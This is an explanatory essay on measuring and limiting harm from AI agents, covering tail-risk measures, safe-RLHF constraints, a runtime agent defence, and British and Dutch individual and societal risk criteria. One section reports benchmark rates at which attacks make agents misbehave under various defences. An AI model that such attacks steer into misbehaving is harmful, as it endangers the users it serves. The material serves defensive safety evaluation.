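If all runs are sorted from lowest to highest cost, Q(q) is the cost of the run a fraction q of the way along, and w(q) is its weight. The weights average 1 and never fall as cost rises. Equal weights give the mean, and spreading all the weight evenly over the worst 5% gives the CVaR. With w(q) = 2q, the example agent's weighted cost is 10 × (0.98² − 0.90²) + 100 × (1 − 0.98²) ≈ 5.5, compared with a mean of 2.8.

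### Stochastic dominance

People who disagree about the weights can still agree that one policy is safer if it does at least as well at every quantile. This is first-order stochastic dominance. A new policy's costs are stochastically smaller than a reference policy's if

P(C_new > r) ≤ P(C_ref > r) for every level r.

Suppose the reference policy has a cost of 0 in 80% of runs, 10 in 17% and 100 in 3%. The example agent passes because its cost exceeds 0 in 10% of runs and 10 in 2%, compared with 20% and 3% for the reference policy. Many pairs of policies cannot be ranked this way. For example, an agent with a cost of 0 in 97.5% of runs and 100 in 2.5% has a lower mean cost and fewer harmful runs than the example agent, but more runs with a cost of 100, so neither passes when the other is the reference.

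Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation*, bring this comparison to language models with a method called RAD (Risk-sensitive Alignment via Dominance). The reference is the model before safety training. Exact dominance is difficult to train for, so RAD adds up the improvements across quantiles and requires a total of at least κ (kappa):

∫₀¹ w(q) max(Q_ref(q) − Q_new(q), 0) dq ≥ κ.

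The maximum discards every quantile at which the new model is worse, so Chittepu and colleagues caution that this surrogate does not by itself certify dominance. They prove that the spectral risk falls by at least κ minus the weighted total of the amounts by which the new model is worse, and they report that this total typically approaches zero by the end of training.

The caveat matters even when all the weight is on the tail. Suppose the reference policy has a cost of 10 on every run, and a new policy has a cost of 0 on 99% of runs and 500 on the other 1%. With CVaR weights on the worst 10%, the improvements add up to 9, so the new policy meets a requirement of κ = 9, but its CVaR is 50, up from the reference's 10. A developer who uses RAD therefore needs to measure the losses as well as the gains.

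The team trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model with seven weightings, using three random starts for each, and set κ to 10. For a fair comparison, they gave Safe RLHF an average-cost limit of −10, because the reference model's average cost was about zero. The cost model rated 55% of the reference model's responses safe, compared with 93% for Safe RLHF and 97% for RAD with CVaR weights. Four other weightings scored from 94% to 96%. Equal weights scored 92% and the VaR version 88%, both below Safe RLHF and with wide variation between runs.

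The trade-off is clearest in the CVaR version, which had lower tail costs than Safe RLHF but a higher average cost, and the reward model preferred its responses less often. On HarmBench, a separate set of harmful requests, GPT-4o-mini judged which of two responses was less harmful. The CVaR version won 29% of comparisons with Safe RLHF, lost 25% and tied the rest, a difference well within the variation between training runs. The version whose weights rise exponentially did better, winning 28% and losing 20%.

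As in Safe RLHF, the costs are scores learned from rankings, so the responses in the tail aren't necessarily the most damaging ones.

### Almost-sure and statewise constraints

An almost-sure constraint allows no exceptions:

P(C ≤ d) = 1.

The example agent fails at d = 20 because of its 20 worst runs, and would fail even if only one run in a trillion exceeded the limit. An algorithm can enforce a limit on a run's total cost one step at a time, which is a practical advantage. Wachi and colleagues show that such a limit is equivalent to requiring each step's cost to fit within the remaining budget. The main difficulty is that an agent working with outside software and other people can rarely rule out every harmful result, so the constraint may leave it with almost nothing it can do.

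A statewise constraint requires safety from every starting state, instead of on average over all of them. Ma, Guan and colleagues (2021), in *Feasible Actor-Critic*, define it as

E[C | the run starts in state s] ≤ d for every feasible s.

Suppose that 100 of the example agent's 1,000 runs start with a medical request. If 18 of those runs have a cost of 100 and 10 have a cost of 10, the expected cost of a medical request is 19. The other 900 runs then have an expected cost of 1 each. The overall mean is 2.8, within the budget of 3, but the agent fails the statewise constraint.

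A state is infeasible if no policy could be safe from it, such as when a car is already too close to an obstacle to stop. The method of Ma and colleagues uses a neural network to estimate a separate penalty on cost for each starting state. The penalty keeps growing for an infeasible state, so a very large penalty is a sign that the state may be infeasible.

The statewise method was tested on two simulated tasks in which a machine collects bonuses while avoiding obstacles, with a limit of 10% on the share of dangerous actions. Under three methods that limit only the expected value, between 47 and 77 of every 100 test runs exceeded the limit. The case with 47 had an average of 9.8%, which is within the limit. The statewise method reduced the number of runs over the limit to 3 on one task and 8 on the other, but it collected less reward than the other methods. Its average share of dangerous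 actions was about 6%, so some of the improvement comes from being safer overall.

The constraints are related as follows.

| Constraint | What it also guarantees | Main price |
|---|---|---|
| Almost-sure: C ≤ d | Every other limit in this table that has the same d | Least reward; often impossible to meet |
| CVaR of worst fraction β ≤ d | P(C > d) ≤ β, and a mean of at most d | Needs many samples of rare runs |
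| Spectral measure ≤ d | A mean of at most d | Somebody must choose the weights |
| Chance: P(C > d) ≤ δ | No limit on the mean or the CVaR | Hard to optimise; ignores severity above d |
| Dominance over a reference | Mean, VaR, CVaR and spectral measures no higher than the reference's | Cannot rank many policies; depends on the reference |
| Statewise mean ≤ d | An overall mean of at most d, if every starting state is feasible | Less reward; one constraint per state |

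### A tail-risk budget for a multi-step agent

Tail-risk-aware Agent Safety (TAS) applies a spectral measure while an agent is working, without retraining the model. Pan, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-risk-aware Agent Safety*, give each task one cost budget for all of its steps. Before an action goes ahead, TAS does the following:

1. It samples several possible results of the action.
2. It scores the cost of each result with a set of rules and a language model.
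3. It computes a weighted average of the highest costs, with the most weight on the worst.
4. It compares this tail score with what remains of the task's budget.

If the score fits within the remaining budget, the agent continues. Otherwise, TAS rejects the action and has the agent try another. After about three failed attempts, it ends the task with a safe standard response. Risks taken early leave less of the budget for later steps, so a series of individually tolerable actions can use it up.

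Pan and colleagues compared TAS with eleven existing defences on three benchmarks, two of which measure how often an attacker makes the agent misbehave. The AgentDojo figures below are for GPT-5.2 alone, and the other figures are averages over GPT-4o, GPT-5.2 and two open models.

| Benchmark and measure | No defence | Best existing defence | TAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent Security Bench, first group of attacks that succeed | 77% | 64% | 45% |
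| Agent Security Bench, second group | 49% | 46% | 30% |
| Agent Security Bench, third group | 85% | 64% | 35% |
| Agent-SafetyBench, safety score (higher is better) | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.66 |
| AgentDojo, attacks that succeed | 6.8% | 1.4% | 1.4% |

On AgentDojo, the best existing defence matched TAS on safety but reduced the share of tasks GPT-5.2 completed from 77% to 50%, while TAS reduced it only to 76%. On Agent Security Bench, the rate at which attacks still succeed is very high for an agent that handles money or medicines.

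The team also replaced the tail score with an average. In the first group of attacks, the success rate rose from 45% to 79%, about the same as with no defence. This suggests that the tail score is important, but the comparison may exaggerate the difference because the same budget is a looser limit on the average, which is never higher than the tail score for the same set of costs.

Sampling also limits what TAS can detect. If an action has a 1 in 1,000 chance of a disastrous result, 20 samples will miss that result 98% of the time. Each task also starts with a new budget, even if it is for the same user, and regardless of what the agent has just done to other people.

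### Why pooled costs cannot separate A, B and C

Suppose a developer pools the tasks of all users and measures cost per task, with 1 for a death and 0 otherwise. Let C be the cost of one task drawn at random, over all the ways a year might turn out. Since C is either 0 or 1, its mean is the probability that C = 1, which determines its whole distribution. This mean is 10⁻⁸ in all three deployments.

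Křetínský and Meggendorfer point out that CVaR depends only on the cumulative distribution, so two costs with the same distribution have the same CVaR. The same is true of the mean, chance constraints, VaR, spectral measures and almost-sure constraints. A, B and C match at every quantile, so none of these can give them different scores, and dominance can't rank them either.

The argument doesn't depend on deaths or on these particular figures. Any pooled distribution is a mixture,

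F(c) = Σ p_g F_g(c),

where g is a group of users or a kind of year, p_g is its share of the tasks and F_g is the distribution of cost within it. Different groups can produce the same mixture, and a measure of F alone can't recover them. A more extreme tail doesn't help. The CVaR of the worst millionth of tasks is 0.01 in all three deployments, and the CVaR of the worst hundred-millionth is 1 in all three.

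Tail measures do reflect the severity of harm within a task. Suppose that in another deployment each task has a 5 × 10⁻¹⁰ chance of killing 20 people at once, perhaps through a wrong instruction to a hospital. The expected toll is still 20 deaths a year. Over the worst 5 × 10⁻¹⁰ of tasks, the CVaR is 20 in this deployment and 1 in A. But over the worst 5% of tasks, both have a CVaR of 2 × 10⁻⁷. When harm is rarer than the tail fraction β and every other task causes no harm, the CVaR is the mean divided by β. A CVaR limit at the 5% or 10% tail fractions common in machine learning would then add nothing to an expected-cost budget.

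Telling the deployments apart requires a different unit of measurement. The developer can identify B by calculating the risk for each user separately, and C by looking at the distribution of the yearly total.

| Measure | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of a death on a random task | 10⁻⁸ | 10⁻⁸ | 10⁻⁸ |
| Chance of a death on a task of the most exposed user | 10⁻⁸ | 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻⁸ |
| Chance of more than 100 deaths in a year | almost 0 | almost 0 | 0.001 |
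| Average deaths in the worst 1 in 1,000 years | about 37 | about 37 | 20,000 |

The last two rows apply a chance constraint and a CVaR to the yearly total. Both identify C, although neither could when applied to single tasks. They don't separate A from B, because 20 deaths among 10,000 people produce nearly the same yearly totals as 20 deaths among 10 million.

### When a statewise constraint helps

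This argument doesn't seem to apply to statewise constraints, which are set for each starting state separately instead of pooling the states. Ma and colleagues make a related criticism of percentile constraints, which still average over starting states and so can allow some of them to be unsafe.

A statewise constraint works for B if the starting state shows who is vulnerable. Suppose the state includes the user's medical record and the limit is 10⁻⁸ expected deaths per task. Requests from vulnerable users have a risk of 10⁻⁵, so the policy fails. But if the agent sees only the message "reorder my usual medicines", and vulnerable people send one in every thousand such messages, the expected deaths from that state are averaged over everyone who sends the message. The average is again 10⁻⁸, so the policy meets the limit. A developer who withholds personal data from the agent to protect privacy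 can therefore also hide who bears the risk.

Even with a full medical record, the limit applies to each task, so it doesn't cap the yearly risk for someone who delegates many tasks.

C is harder. The faulty update changes the policy that all users share, which a description of one user's task wouldn't normally include. A developer could add the software version to the state and require safety under every version that might be released. The policy would then fail, because the faulty version causes 20,000 deaths in 2 billion tasks, a risk of 10⁻⁵ per task.

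That solution works only when the shared cause is already present at the start of the task. An agent might instead consult a medicines database while it works, and a rare error in the database could mislead it in thousands of tasks on the same day. Before the agent looks anything up, every task can have an expected cost of 10⁻⁸, so the policy meets the statewise constraint, but the deaths still come all at once. The constraint limits each task's risk, which is the same whether or not other tasks fail on the same day.

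## Limits on the risk to any one person

Many safety regulators limit a person's yearly risk directly, which a limit on each task cannot do. Individual risk is the probability per year that a specified person, or a typical member of a specified group, suffers a given harm from an activity. For deaths, TU Delft writes it as

IR = P_f × P_d|f,

where P_f is the yearly probability of an accident and P_d|f is the probability that the person dies if it happens. The yearly risk of 2 × 10⁻⁶ to each user in deployment C is a product of this kind.

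The formula ignores how many other people die in the same accident. Stanley, Nicholls and colleagues point out in *Risk tolerability targets; misconceived, misunderstood and misapplied* (2018) that two events can give the same individual risk even if one harms a single person and the other kills more than 100. They also stress that individual risk includes every hazard a person faces. Someone who relies on three agents, each with a 1 in 20,000 chance of killing them per year, has a total yearly risk of 3 in 20,000 from them, although each developer sees only its own share.

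### Whose risk to measure

The simplest limit on individual risk is an average over a group. *Why De Minimis?* (Adler, 2007) translates the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's safety goal for reactor accidents into a yearly risk of prompt death of 1 in 2 million for an average person living near a plant. Other American agencies look at people with more exposure than average. The Food and Drug Administration considers someone who eats more of a cancer-causing additive than 90% of consumers do, and the Environmental Protection Agency considers the person with the greatest exposure to a cancer-causing air pollutant.

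British regulators usually assess a hypothetical person, whom they define by a fixed relation to the hazard, such as a healthy worker who spends exactly forty hours a week near a chemical. The Health and Safety Executive explains that assessing every real person would take too long, and that a regulator may need to act before anyone is exposed. The method also prevents an employer from meeting a risk limit by dismissing workers after a few weeks and hiring new ones. If regulators assessed only real people, an agent's developer could benefit in the same way from a high turnover of users. If each of deployment B's vulnerable users left after a month and a new one took their place, no real person would bear the full 1 in 500 risk, but a hypothetical user who stayed all year still would.

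Dutch regulators calculate the risk to an unprotected person who is always present at one location. The result describes the location, so planners can draw lines of equal risk on a map and decide where to allow houses. Around an airport, these lines follow the runway and the flight paths. The risk from an AI agent can't be mapped this way, but a developer could calculate it for a fixed pattern of use, such as that of someone who orders all their medicines through the agent and never checks the orders.

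### Britain's three regions

Britain's limits on individual risk grew out of a dispute over nuclear power. Sir Frank Layfield, who led the public inquiry into the Sizewell B power station, recommended in 1986 that the Health and Safety Executive publish guidelines on tolerable risk, and he wanted them to be based on public opinion. Until then, experts had usually decided such questions, and many of them thought the public could not understand the numbers. The Executive published its guidelines in 1988, and in 2001 it extended the framework to all the hazards it regulates.

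The framework divides risks into three regions. In the unacceptable region, the activity has to stop or become safer whatever its benefits, unless there are exceptional reasons to continue. In the tolerable region, the activity may continue if those responsible assess the risk properly, keep it as low as reasonably practicable and review it periodically. In the broadly acceptable region, the risk is comparable to those that people treat as trivial in daily life. Regulators don't usually press for further reductions, although the legal duty to take reasonably practicable precautions still applies.

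*Reducing risks, protecting people*, the 2001 document, gives numerical boundaries for risks of death. The comparisons in the last column come from the earlier nuclear document and describe Britain around 1990.

| Yearly risk of death | Boundary | Comparable risk |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | Upper limit for workers | Work in high-risk groups within industries such as mining |
| 1 in 10,000 | Upper limit for members of the public who have a risk imposed on them | Roughly a woman's risk of dying as a result of having a child |
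| 1 in 1,000,000 | Between tolerable and broadly acceptable, for everyone | A gas fire or explosion at home |

The Health and Safety Executive warns that these limits are "merely guidelines to be interpreted with commonsense" and may need adjusting for public concern. It also says that the upper limits "rarely bite". They were meant for the activities that are hardest to control, and most industries do much better. In 1999/2000, accidents killed about 1 in 13,000 workers in agriculture, forestry and related work, and about 1 in 21,000 in construction. Both rates were far below the limit, although these industries were among the most dangerous in the country.

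The Executive sets stricter figures where safety costs less. It generally advises against new housing near a chemical plant if the yearly risk to a hypothetical resident is above 10 in a million, a tenth of the upper limit for the public. Refusing permission for a house costs little compared with making an existing neighbourhood safer. The same reasoning would favour stricter limits for an agent's new features than for those that many people already depend on.

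### Equity, utility and technology

The Health and Safety Executive says regulators' criteria combine three "pure" types. An equity-based criterion gives everyone a right to a certain level of protection, usually by setting a maximum risk for any individual. A utility-based criterion compares the benefit of a precaution with its cost. A technology-based criterion requires the best available controls, whatever the circumstances.

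Equity, utility and technology each cause problems when used as the only criterion. Equity can force regulators to plan for unrealistic worst cases, and utility places no upper limit on the risk that one person bears. A technology-based rule could require furniture makers to work in rooms as clean as a medicine factory's. The British framework relies mainly on equity in the unacceptable region and on utility in the other two regions, with technology as a secondary criterion in all three.

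An expected-cost budget is neither equity-based nor utility-based, because it doesn't guarantee protection to any individual and doesn't require anyone to check whether a further precaution would be worth its cost.

Domestic gas shows why an average isn't enough. In the second half of the 1990s, the yearly risk of death from gas, averaged over the population of Great Britain, was 1 in 1,510,000. This was below the broadly acceptable boundary, so the average alone would have given the Health and Safety Executive little reason to do more. But some landlords were skipping simple safety checks to save money, which put their tenants, often young people, at greater risk. The Executive responded with enforcement and publicity about annual checks.

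It does not say how much greater the tenants' risk was, but a small group can easily fall in a different risk region from the population as a whole. If 1% of the population had borne half of the total risk, each person in that group would have had a yearly risk of 50 ÷ 1,510,000, or about 1 in 30,000.

### The Dutch limit

The Netherlands limits the risk to any one person from industrial hazards to 10⁻⁶ a year, the level at which British regulators usually stop pressing for improvements. According to TU Delft, this limit applies to homes and schools in both new and existing situations. Less vulnerable places, such as small offices, may have a risk of 10⁻⁵ in existing situations but should aim for 10⁻⁶. A risk of 10⁻⁶ every year would shorten an average life by about a day, and a risk of 10⁻³ would shorten it by more than three years.

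Dutch advisers on flood defences proposed a more general rule that takes account of choice and benefit:

IR < β × 10⁻⁴.

The factor β (beta) is 100 for mountain climbing, 10 for riding a motorcycle, 1 for driving a car, 0.1 for flooding and 0.01 for living near a factory. The advisers derived these values from accident statistics, assuming that people accept the risks they already run. That assumption is questionable because people also live with risks they can't afford to escape.

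### Which limits are still in force

The British figures are still in use, but they are regulators' policy, not law. The Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce's *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025* (2025) calls the 2001 document the primary guidance on how British regulators interpret safety law. Stanley and colleagues report that a chemical company may set its own criteria, but usually has to show that they are at least as strict as those in the 2001 document.

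Legal limits on radiation imply similar risks. The Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce estimates that each millisievert adds about 0.005 percentage points to a person's lifetime chance of a fatal cancer. The added risk from a year at the legal maximum is therefore about 1 in 1,000 for a worker, who may receive 20 millisieverts, and 1 in 20,000 for a member of the public, who may receive 1.

The current dispute is mainly about very low risks. The nuclear regulator's target for public exposure is 0.02 millisieverts a year, which by the same arithmetic is a risk of 1 in a million. In March 2026 the UK government called this target overly conservative because the average person receives 2.6 millisieverts a year from all sources. It said it would not revise the framework or the legal dose limits, but would ask an expert panel to define the framework's terms for the nuclear industry by June. *Government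 'slow walking' on delivering nuclear regulatory overhaul* (Wangmo, 2026) reports that promised clarifications of how to define risk were more than 90 days late at the end of September. The regulator expected to publish revised safety principles in December 2026, according to *Nuclear industry and public invited to shape new regulatory principles for future* (nuclear-news, 2026).

The Dutch figure also appears to be current, since TU Delft teaches it as the criterion in use.

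### The verdicts on A, B and C

Deployment B clearly fails, because each of its 10,000 vulnerable users has a 1 in 500 chance of dying each year, twice the British limit for workers and 20 times the limit for the public. By the Executive's figures from around 1990, a 20-year-old man had a 1 in 1,100 chance of dying from any cause within a year. Joining Deployment B's vulnerable users would have more than tripled his risk.

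In A and C, every user's risk is 2 × 10⁻⁶, which is just inside the tolerable region. The developer may operate the service but must still take reasonably practicable precautions. Individual risk can't distinguish A from C, so British regulators use a separate criterion for accidents that kill 50 people or more.

The right upper limit for an agent's users is less obvious. They aren't its employees, and many of them chose the service, so the risk isn't simply imposed on them. Under the Dutch formula, if using the agent is as voluntary and beneficial as riding a motorcycle, the limit is 10⁻³, and B still fails. B passes only if using the agent is more like mountain climbing. If the victims in A and C were bystanders who got nothing from the service, β would be 0.01 and the limit 10⁻⁶, so both deployments would fail.

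### The moral case for a personal limit

Sven Ove Hansson, a Swedish philosopher, gives an argument that supports treating B differently from A. In Hansson (2000), in *Seven Myths of Risk*, the target is the practice of judging risks by a probability-weighted average of their outcomes. Such an average leaves out who takes the risk and who bears it. It matters, for example, whether people risk their own lives or someone else's to make a fortune. The argument can be set out in five steps:

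1. Exposing a person to a risk is something one does to that person, and it needs a justification.
2. Everyone has a prima facie right, meaning a right that other considerations can override, not to have others put their health or property at risk.
3. Except in unusual cases, only the person's own interest can override this right.
4. A benefit to other people is not, by itself, in that person's interest.
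5. So a large total benefit does not justify the risk to a person who gets too little of it.

Hansson gives the example of a polluting factory whose economic benefits to Sweden outweigh the total harm to health. The neighbours bear all the harm but receive only a small part of the benefit. Hansson also notes an inconsistency. Mainstream economists would not approve of taking money from a rich person against their will to help a poor one, yet risk analysts may accept a rich person endangering a poor one if the rich person gains enough.

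The third step is the most doubtful. Drivers expose pedestrians to a small risk every day, usually without benefiting them. If only a person's own interest could justify this, most ordinary activity would need a special exception. A weaker and more plausible premise is that people may impose small risks on each other when everyone benefits from being allowed to. Pedestrians, for example, also travel by car and receive deliveries. This exchange is fair only if the risks are small or roughly equal, which is a reason to cap individual risk without banning risk altogether.

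Hansson's right does not always lead to the same conclusion as the British limit. Suppose B's vulnerable users would make even more dangerous mistakes with their medicines without an agent. The 1 in 500 risk could then be in their interest, so Hansson would have less reason to object. The risk would still be unacceptable under the British framework, although the Executive might consider this an exceptional reason to allow it.

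Contractualism, a theory of ethics that T. M. Scanlon developed in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), supports the fourth step. Under this theory, a principle is acceptable only if no individual could reasonably reject it, and people's objections are compared one at a time without being added up. In Scanlon's best-known example, a technician trapped under equipment at a television station is receiving painful electric shocks, and rescuing him would interrupt a football match that millions are watching. Scanlon holds that the station should rescue him because no single viewer's loss is nearly as bad as his pain.

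Contractualists disagree about how to apply this to risk. Johann Frick, in *Contractualism and Social Risk* (2015), argues for judging each person's prospects before anyone knows who will be harmed. On that view, a person facing a 1 in 500 risk has a much stronger objection than one facing 1 in 500,000, so B is worse than A. The alternative is to consider the objections of the people who eventually die. They lose their lives in all three deployments, so their objections are equally strong, and the moral case for limiting individual risk is much weaker.

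### Small risks to very many people

If we judge risk by each person's prospects in advance, many people in a large enough population can die without anyone having had a strong objection. For example, each buyer of the car with a 1 in 100,000 yearly chance of a fatal fault has reason to be satisfied, since the average Dutch person's risk of dying in traffic is about four times as high. Yet TU Delft expects public indignation once 10 million of the cars are on the road and 100 people a year die.

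An agent can reach a large population even more easily than a car can. If an agent had a billion users and each faced a 1 in a million risk of death per year, there would be 1,000 deaths a year, even though each user's risk would be within the broadly acceptable region.

Making the individual limit stricter as the number of users grows would be a poor solution, because a person's objection to a 1 in 500 risk is just as strong when few others face it. Stanley and colleagues list this approach among the common mistakes in industry, where some engineers divide the limit for one person by the number of people at risk. By that rule, a service with 1,000 users could expose each of them to 10,000 times as much risk as a service with 10 million.

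The objection does show that an individual limit can't control the total number of deaths. The fourth deployment, which spreads 50 expected deaths a year evenly over all users, passes the British limit for the public, while B fails it with only 20 expected deaths. Anyone who wants to prevent those extra deaths needs a limit on the total as well.

### Ignoring very small risks

Adler objects to the lower boundary of 1 in a million. This boundary is a de minimis test, which makes a decision depend partly on whether a probability is below some very low threshold. Adler considers a range of moral theories and concludes that such tests would be hard to justify for a decision maker who was fully rational and willing to do what morality requires.

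If 10 million users each have a yearly risk of death of 0.9 in a million, nine of them can be expected to die each year, even though each person's risk is below a boundary of 1 in a million. A regulator would treat risks of 0.9 and 1.1 in a million differently, although nothing morally important changes between them. A developer could also divide a risk of 3 in a million equally among four products, so that each falls below the boundary.

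The best argument for ignoring small risks is that regulators have limited time and should spend it on larger ones. Adler agrees that this might justify some thresholds, but finds that nobody has worked out which ones save enough effort to justify the errors they cause. The British boundary is easier to defend than a rule that exempts small risks completely, because the duty to take reasonable precautions still applies below it.

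The argument from limited time is also weaker for an agent than for a scattered hazard. Removing an annual risk of 0.5 in a million from 10 million homes might take 10 million inspections, while one change to an agent's shared policy might remove the same risk for 10 million users, preventing five deaths a year. A developer therefore has good reason to look for such changes even if every user's risk is already below 1 in a million.

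Adler also doubts the defence that a clear threshold makes it easier to check whether officials have followed the rules. Checking requires an estimate of the risk, and people can dispute the estimate. For an AI agent, reviewers could rarely tell a risk of 0.9 in a million from one of 1.1 in a million.

### How finely to group people

Individual risk is usually an average too, even though individual limits were meant to avoid the problems of averaging. To measure a person's risk as a frequency, an analyst has to place that person in a group and count how often its members come to harm. Adler notes that even "the person with the greatest exposure" could turn out to be any of several people. The risk to that person is therefore an average over the candidates.

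Whether the risk is judged acceptable can depend on the choice of group. Suppose all of B's vulnerable users are among the 100,000 who order medicines through the agent, and those 100,000 are all among its 1 million users over 65.

| Group | Members | Expected deaths a year | Average yearly risk | British verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All users | 10,000,000 | 20 | 1 in 500,000 | Tolerable |
| Users over 65 | 1,000,000 | 20 | 1 in 50,000 | Tolerable |
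| Users who order medicines | 100,000 | 20 | 1 in 5,000 | Above the public limit |
| Vulnerable users | 10,000 | 20 | 1 in 500 | Above both upper limits |

Splitting a group can never lower the highest risk in the table. The average for the whole group lies between the averages of its parts, so at least one part has a risk as high as the whole. A developer who wants to pass will therefore prefer large groups, and a critic will prefer small ones. A critic who could make the groups as small as they liked could reject anything that ever kills anyone. In deployment A, for example, they could group together the 20 users who died this year and report a risk of 100%.

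That last grouping is unfair because it uses information that nobody had in advance. A reasonable rule would allow only groups that someone could identify beforehand, from characteristics that affect the risk. Under this rule, A still passes, since no such characteristic predicts who will die, and B still fails. Similarly, the Executive usually constructs a separate hypothetical person for each population exposed to a hazard.

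Under the rule, whether a service is acceptable still depends on what people know. If researchers discovered that a blood test could identify the users most likely to die, a service could become unacceptable even though the number of deaths stayed the same. This makes some sense, because the developer could then warn those users or stop handling their medicines, and the users could object to a risk they know is theirs.

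But the same rule could reward developers for not finding out which users are vulnerable, since they would then have only the average risk of 1 in 500,000 to report. An individual limit therefore needs to come with a duty to search for groups at higher risk, even though measuring a rare harm in a small group takes a lot of data.

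## Limits on accidents that harm many at once

Deployments A and C give every user the same yearly risk, so a limit on individual risk would allow both or neither. Regulators guard against accidents like C's by limiting societal risk, the risk of events that harm many people at once. They usually show societal risk as an F-N curve, which plots the yearly frequency F of events that kill N or more people against N.

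### From a list of accidents to a curve

To draw the curve, an analyst lists the possible accidents and estimates how often each would occur and how many people it would kill. For every number n, the analyst then adds up the frequencies of all accidents that kill at least n people. TU Delft's *Risk Curve* gives the example of a system with two possible accidents. One kills 10 people and has a yearly probability of 0.01, and the other kills 100 and has a yearly probability of 0.001.

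| Number of deaths, n | Accidents that kill at least n | F(n) per year | Sum of F(n) over these values of n |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 10 | Both | 0.011 | 10 × 0.011 = 0.11 |
| 11 to 100 | The larger one | 0.001 | 90 × 0.001 = 0.09 |
| Over 100 | Neither | 0 | 0 |
| All | | | 0.20 |

The total of 0.20 is also the expected number of deaths a year, 10 × 0.01 + 100 × 0.001. In general,

E[N] = F(1) + F(2) + F(3) + …

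This works because an accident that kills 10 people counts once in each of F(1) to F(10), and so ten times in the sum. The average can therefore be calculated from the curve, but different curves can have the same average. A system that kills one person every five years also has an expected toll of 0.2 deaths a year, but its curve stops at n = 1.

Engineers draw these curves on logarithmic scales so that very rare and very large accidents fit on the same plot as common and small ones. A famous example comes from a petrochemical store on soft ground in Tokyo Bay, where an earthquake could have broken the tanks. According to TU Delft, the project's engineers convinced the regulator by plotting the store's risk next to the risks of existing engineering works around the world. They assumed that society finds those existing risks acceptable.

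### The British and Dutch criteria

A criterion line is a line on the plot above which a regulator judges the risk intolerable. It usually has the form

F(n) ≤ C/n^α for every n.

The constant C (unrelated to deployment C) is the highest permitted frequency of accidents that kill anyone. The exponent α (alpha) sets how steeply the line falls. An accident that kills ten times as many people has to be ten times rarer if α = 1 and 100 times rarer if α = 2, so with α = 2 the limit tightens faster than the number of deaths rises.

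Britain has officially adopted a limit for only one size of accident. Under the Health and Safety Executive's 2001 criterion, the risk of an accident that kills 50 or more people in one event is intolerable if its estimated frequency is above 1 in 5,000 a year (2 × 10⁻⁴). The number comes from a political judgement about Canvey Island on the Thames, where people live beside a cluster of industrial installations. *Lee's Loss Prevention in the Process Industries* traces the investigation there to a proposal to withdraw planning permission for an additional refinery. The first report appeared in 1978, Parliament discussed the findings, and ministers decided that the risk, after improvements, was just tolerable. The Executive warns that the criterion may not be valid for very different hazards, such as a burst dam or a crush in a sports stadium.

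HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, a since-withdrawn document for inspectors of major chemical sites, extended the point into a line by assuming α = 1. Since 50 × 2 × 10⁻⁴ = 0.01, the limit is F(n) ≤ 0.01/n. But the same guidance told inspectors not to enforce reductions in purely societal risks. O'Donnell's *Recent Developments in the Use of Societal Risk Assessment* (2009) reports that about 50 of Britain's roughly 1,400 major hazard sites exceeded the criterion.

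The Dutch line for industrial sites is steeper, at F(n) ≤ 10⁻³/n² a year. At 50 deaths it allows a frequency of 4 × 10⁻⁷ a year, which is 500 times stricter than the British figure. According to *The use of individual and societal risk criteria*, a study of Dutch flood policy, the government developed this line for filling stations that sell liquefied petroleum gas and later applied it to every site under the European directive on major accidents. The line isn't an absolute limit either, because Dutch authorities can approve a site above it if they give reasons. They must also justify the risk from a site below it.

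Flanders also sets a maximum number of casualties for any accident at a site, however unlikely. Critics find it illogical to combine this maximum with a criterion based on probability. *Can the theory of risk evaluation and management be applied* (Schaerlaekens, 2025) defends the maximum with three rules from the philosopher Nicholas Rescher, in order of priority: dismiss unrealistic possibilities, avoid catastrophes, and minimise expected deaths. The defence depends on the first rule, because somebody has to decide which accidents are too improbable to consider.

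### Evans and Verlander's objection

In *What Is Wrong with Criterion FN-Lines for Judging the Tolerability of Risk?*, Evans and Verlander (1997) argue that criterion FN-lines are inconsistent and can lead to unreasonable conclusions.

The unreasonable conclusions arise because a system fails if its curve is above the line at any point, however low the curve is elsewhere. Suppose the limit is 0.01/n. A site whose only possible accident kills 10 people, with a frequency of 0.0011 a year, is slightly above the line and fails, although its expected toll is only 0.011 deaths a year. Another site, whose curve follows the line exactly up to 1,000 deaths, passes with an expected toll of 0.01 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/1,000), or about 0.075 deaths a year. Høj, in *F-N Criterion lines*, finds a 7.5-fold difference in expected deaths between two systems that both just meet such a line.

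The charge of inconsistency is about combining two systems. Evans and Høj (2023), in *FN-criterion lines, criticism by Evans and Verlander*, use a limit of 1/n per year on accidents that kill at least n people, and two systems that exactly meet it. One has an accident every 10 years that kills 10 people, and the other has an accident every 100 years that kills 100. Adding the two limits gives the pair a limit of 2/n. Accidents that kill at least 10 people then happen 0.11 times a year against a limit of 0.2, and accidents that kill 100 happen 0.01 times a year against a limit of 0.02. The pair therefore never exceeds 55% of its limit, although each system alone reaches its own.

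An owner could exploit this by having the two systems assessed together. If both accidents became 50% more frequent, each system would fail on its own, but the pair would pass because accidents that kill at least 10 people would occur 0.165 times a year, below the pair's limit of 0.2. A regulator could prevent this by holding the pair to the original limit of 1/n. But then the original pair would fail, because its frequency of 0.11 exceeds the limit of 0.1, even though each system passes alone.

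Evans and Verlander would replace the line with a rule that minimises expected disutility, or average harm:

D = Σ fᵢ u(nᵢ).

Here fᵢ is the yearly frequency of accident i, nᵢ is the number of people it kills, and u(n) measures how bad an accident that kills n people is. If u(n) = n, then D is the expected number of deaths per year. The D of two systems combined is the sum of their separate values, so the pair stays within the combined allowance if both systems are within their own allowances, and exceeds it if both exceed theirs. The rule ranks the available options, but a regulator who wants a limit still has to choose a maximum for D.

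The British regulator, HSE, partly agreed. In guidance it has since withdrawn, it preferred to judge whether a site had done enough by expected deaths rather than by a measure that gives large accidents extra weight. O'Donnell still considers the F-N curve the generally accepted way to present societal risk, because a single expected value is less informative, and says a 1998 paper by I. L. Hirst dealt with the objection. These positions are compatible, since a regulator can look at the whole curve and still decide by average harm.

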